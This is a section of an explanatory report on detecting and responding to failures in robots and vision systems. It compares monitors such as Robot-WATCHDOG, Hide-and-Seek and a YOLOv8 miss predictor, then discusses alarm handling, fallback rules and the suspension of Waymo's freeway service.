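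### How well current detectors work

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) monitors robot arms with a graph of tracked objects. Its best score uses geometry instead of a trained network. For each object, it measures the distance to the nearest path that an object with the same label took in a successful demonstration. It adds a penalty when two objects' movements are related in an unusual way, and sums the results over all objects. The score can therefore detect a cup in the wrong place relative to a plate, even if the arm's movement looks normal.

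| Task | Failure steps detected | False alarms in normal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table (existing data) | 70% | 12% |
| Storing dishes | 73% | 20% |
| Sorting vegetables | 100% | 14% |
| Sorting groceries | 77% | 3% |
| Setting a table (new data) | 95% | 8% |
| Sorting waste on a conveyor belt | 55% | 10% |

These figures count individual time steps and are averaged over loose thresholds, which nominally allow at least one false alarm in 80–95% of normal episodes. That would be far too many for a working robot. The geometric score did best with much stricter thresholds, which nominally allow false alarms in 5–15% of normal episodes.

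A graph neural network that predicts the objects' movements detected 33% of failure steps in the four existing tasks, compared with 80% for the geometric score. It detected 59% on the conveyor belt, where the objects never start in the same positions.

Robot-WATCHDOG would have difficulty with the cup rule. If an object has a new label, the system has no demonstrated path to compare it with. The system tracks only the objects that matter to the task, which prevents false alarms about harmless clutter but could also cause it to miss a hearing aid. It records only each object's centre, so it can't detect a tilted cup. Its score is a sum over objects and pairs of objects, so the score would rise in larger scenes even when nothing was wrong.

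Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitor the internal activity of vision-language-action models. A small network takes this activity as input and outputs a failure score at every step. Its training labels record only whether each run succeeded. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushes the scores after the sharpest rise above those before it, so the network learns roughly when a run went wrong.

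The table compares this detector with a standard measure of unfamiliarity, the Mahalanobis distance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%:

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek: seen → unseen tasks | Unfamiliarity: seen → unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 85.2% → 83.4% | 67.0% → 51.3% |
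| π0, simulated | 88.5% → 89.2% | 78.8% → 63.4% |
| π0.5, simulated | 85.6% → 71.3% | 63.7% → 61.1% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 96.6% → 91.4% | 68.3% → 68.1% |
| π0.5, real arm in a kitchen | 96.8% → 97.2% | 77.9% → 63.0% |

The unfamiliarity measure performs close to chance for OpenVLA on unseen tasks, probably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot does it well. Hide-and-Seek transfers much better but still makes many errors. Its balanced accuracy of 71.3% means its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 57 percentage points. If 20% of successful runs caused a false alarm, it would miss 37% of failures.

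Park and colleagues' detector takes about a millisecond per step, compared with 2.3 seconds for a vision-language model that judged the same runs less accurately. However, it learns from task success, and some of the robots that Peng and colleagues tested broke safety rules in successful runs. Using such runs would train the detector to treat these violations as normal.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor for cases where a vision system misses an object without any sign of uncertainty. The monitor predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used detector, has missed a person in an image. It is trained on images labelled by whether the detector found everyone, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model. If the features match poorly, the monitor rejects the image.

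Without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three standard unfamiliarity measures based on YOLOv8's features raised the figure only to 65.1–65.5%, because YOLOv8 often misses people in ordinary scenes. Part of the monitor's gain may come from rejecting crowded images, since a single missed person makes an image unsafe.

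The monitor helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including sketches, paintings and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, so YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold set on ordinary photographs, so its 5% false-alarm rate may not hold for these images.

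### Responding to an alarm

A robot can ask a person for help, but frequent false alarms burden that person. Suppose 1% of runs go wrong, and a monitor detects 80% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of normal runs. Only about 7% of its alarms would be genuine, and the person may start to ignore them.

The robot also has to ask for help early enough. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent in a computer game where the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert for the next action. When it asked because it was uncertain about its own actions, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain.

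To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the game images, it asked in 11% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the agent's internal features, it asked in 6% of steps with the coin and 13% without. The internal features apparently didn't represent the coin. An unknown-type score based on a robot's own features could miss a hearing aid for the same reason, so features from a separate vision model may be safer.

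The robot can also fall back to a simpler rule. If the unknown-type score is high, it can keep the cup 10 cm from every object. If there are too many nearby objects for a learned barrier function, it can use a hand-written distance rule and slow down, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A learned fallback policy has the same weakness in unfamiliar scenes as the main policy, so Seo and colleagues' filter takes over before the robot leaves familiar states.

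Stopping, often the simplest response, isn't always safe. A sudden stop can spill a full cup, and a robot that stands still can't avoid a trolley rolling towards it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Feldman and colleagues' monitor signals the pilot to abort the manoeuvre instead. Engineers need to define in advance a state in which the system can safely remain, and the alarm has to come early enough for the system to reach it. For example, a car at 30 m/s travels 7.5 m during a 0.25-second warning.

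### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The department considered the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

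These accounts describe what the cars did but don't establish which component failed. The regulator could respond without knowing this, because banning the cars from freeways prevents freeway incidents whatever their cause. The ban applies before a trip begins. A car that detects a problem while already on a freeway still needs a safe way to leave the traffic, since other vehicles may hit it if it stops in a lane. The ban also rules out freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely.
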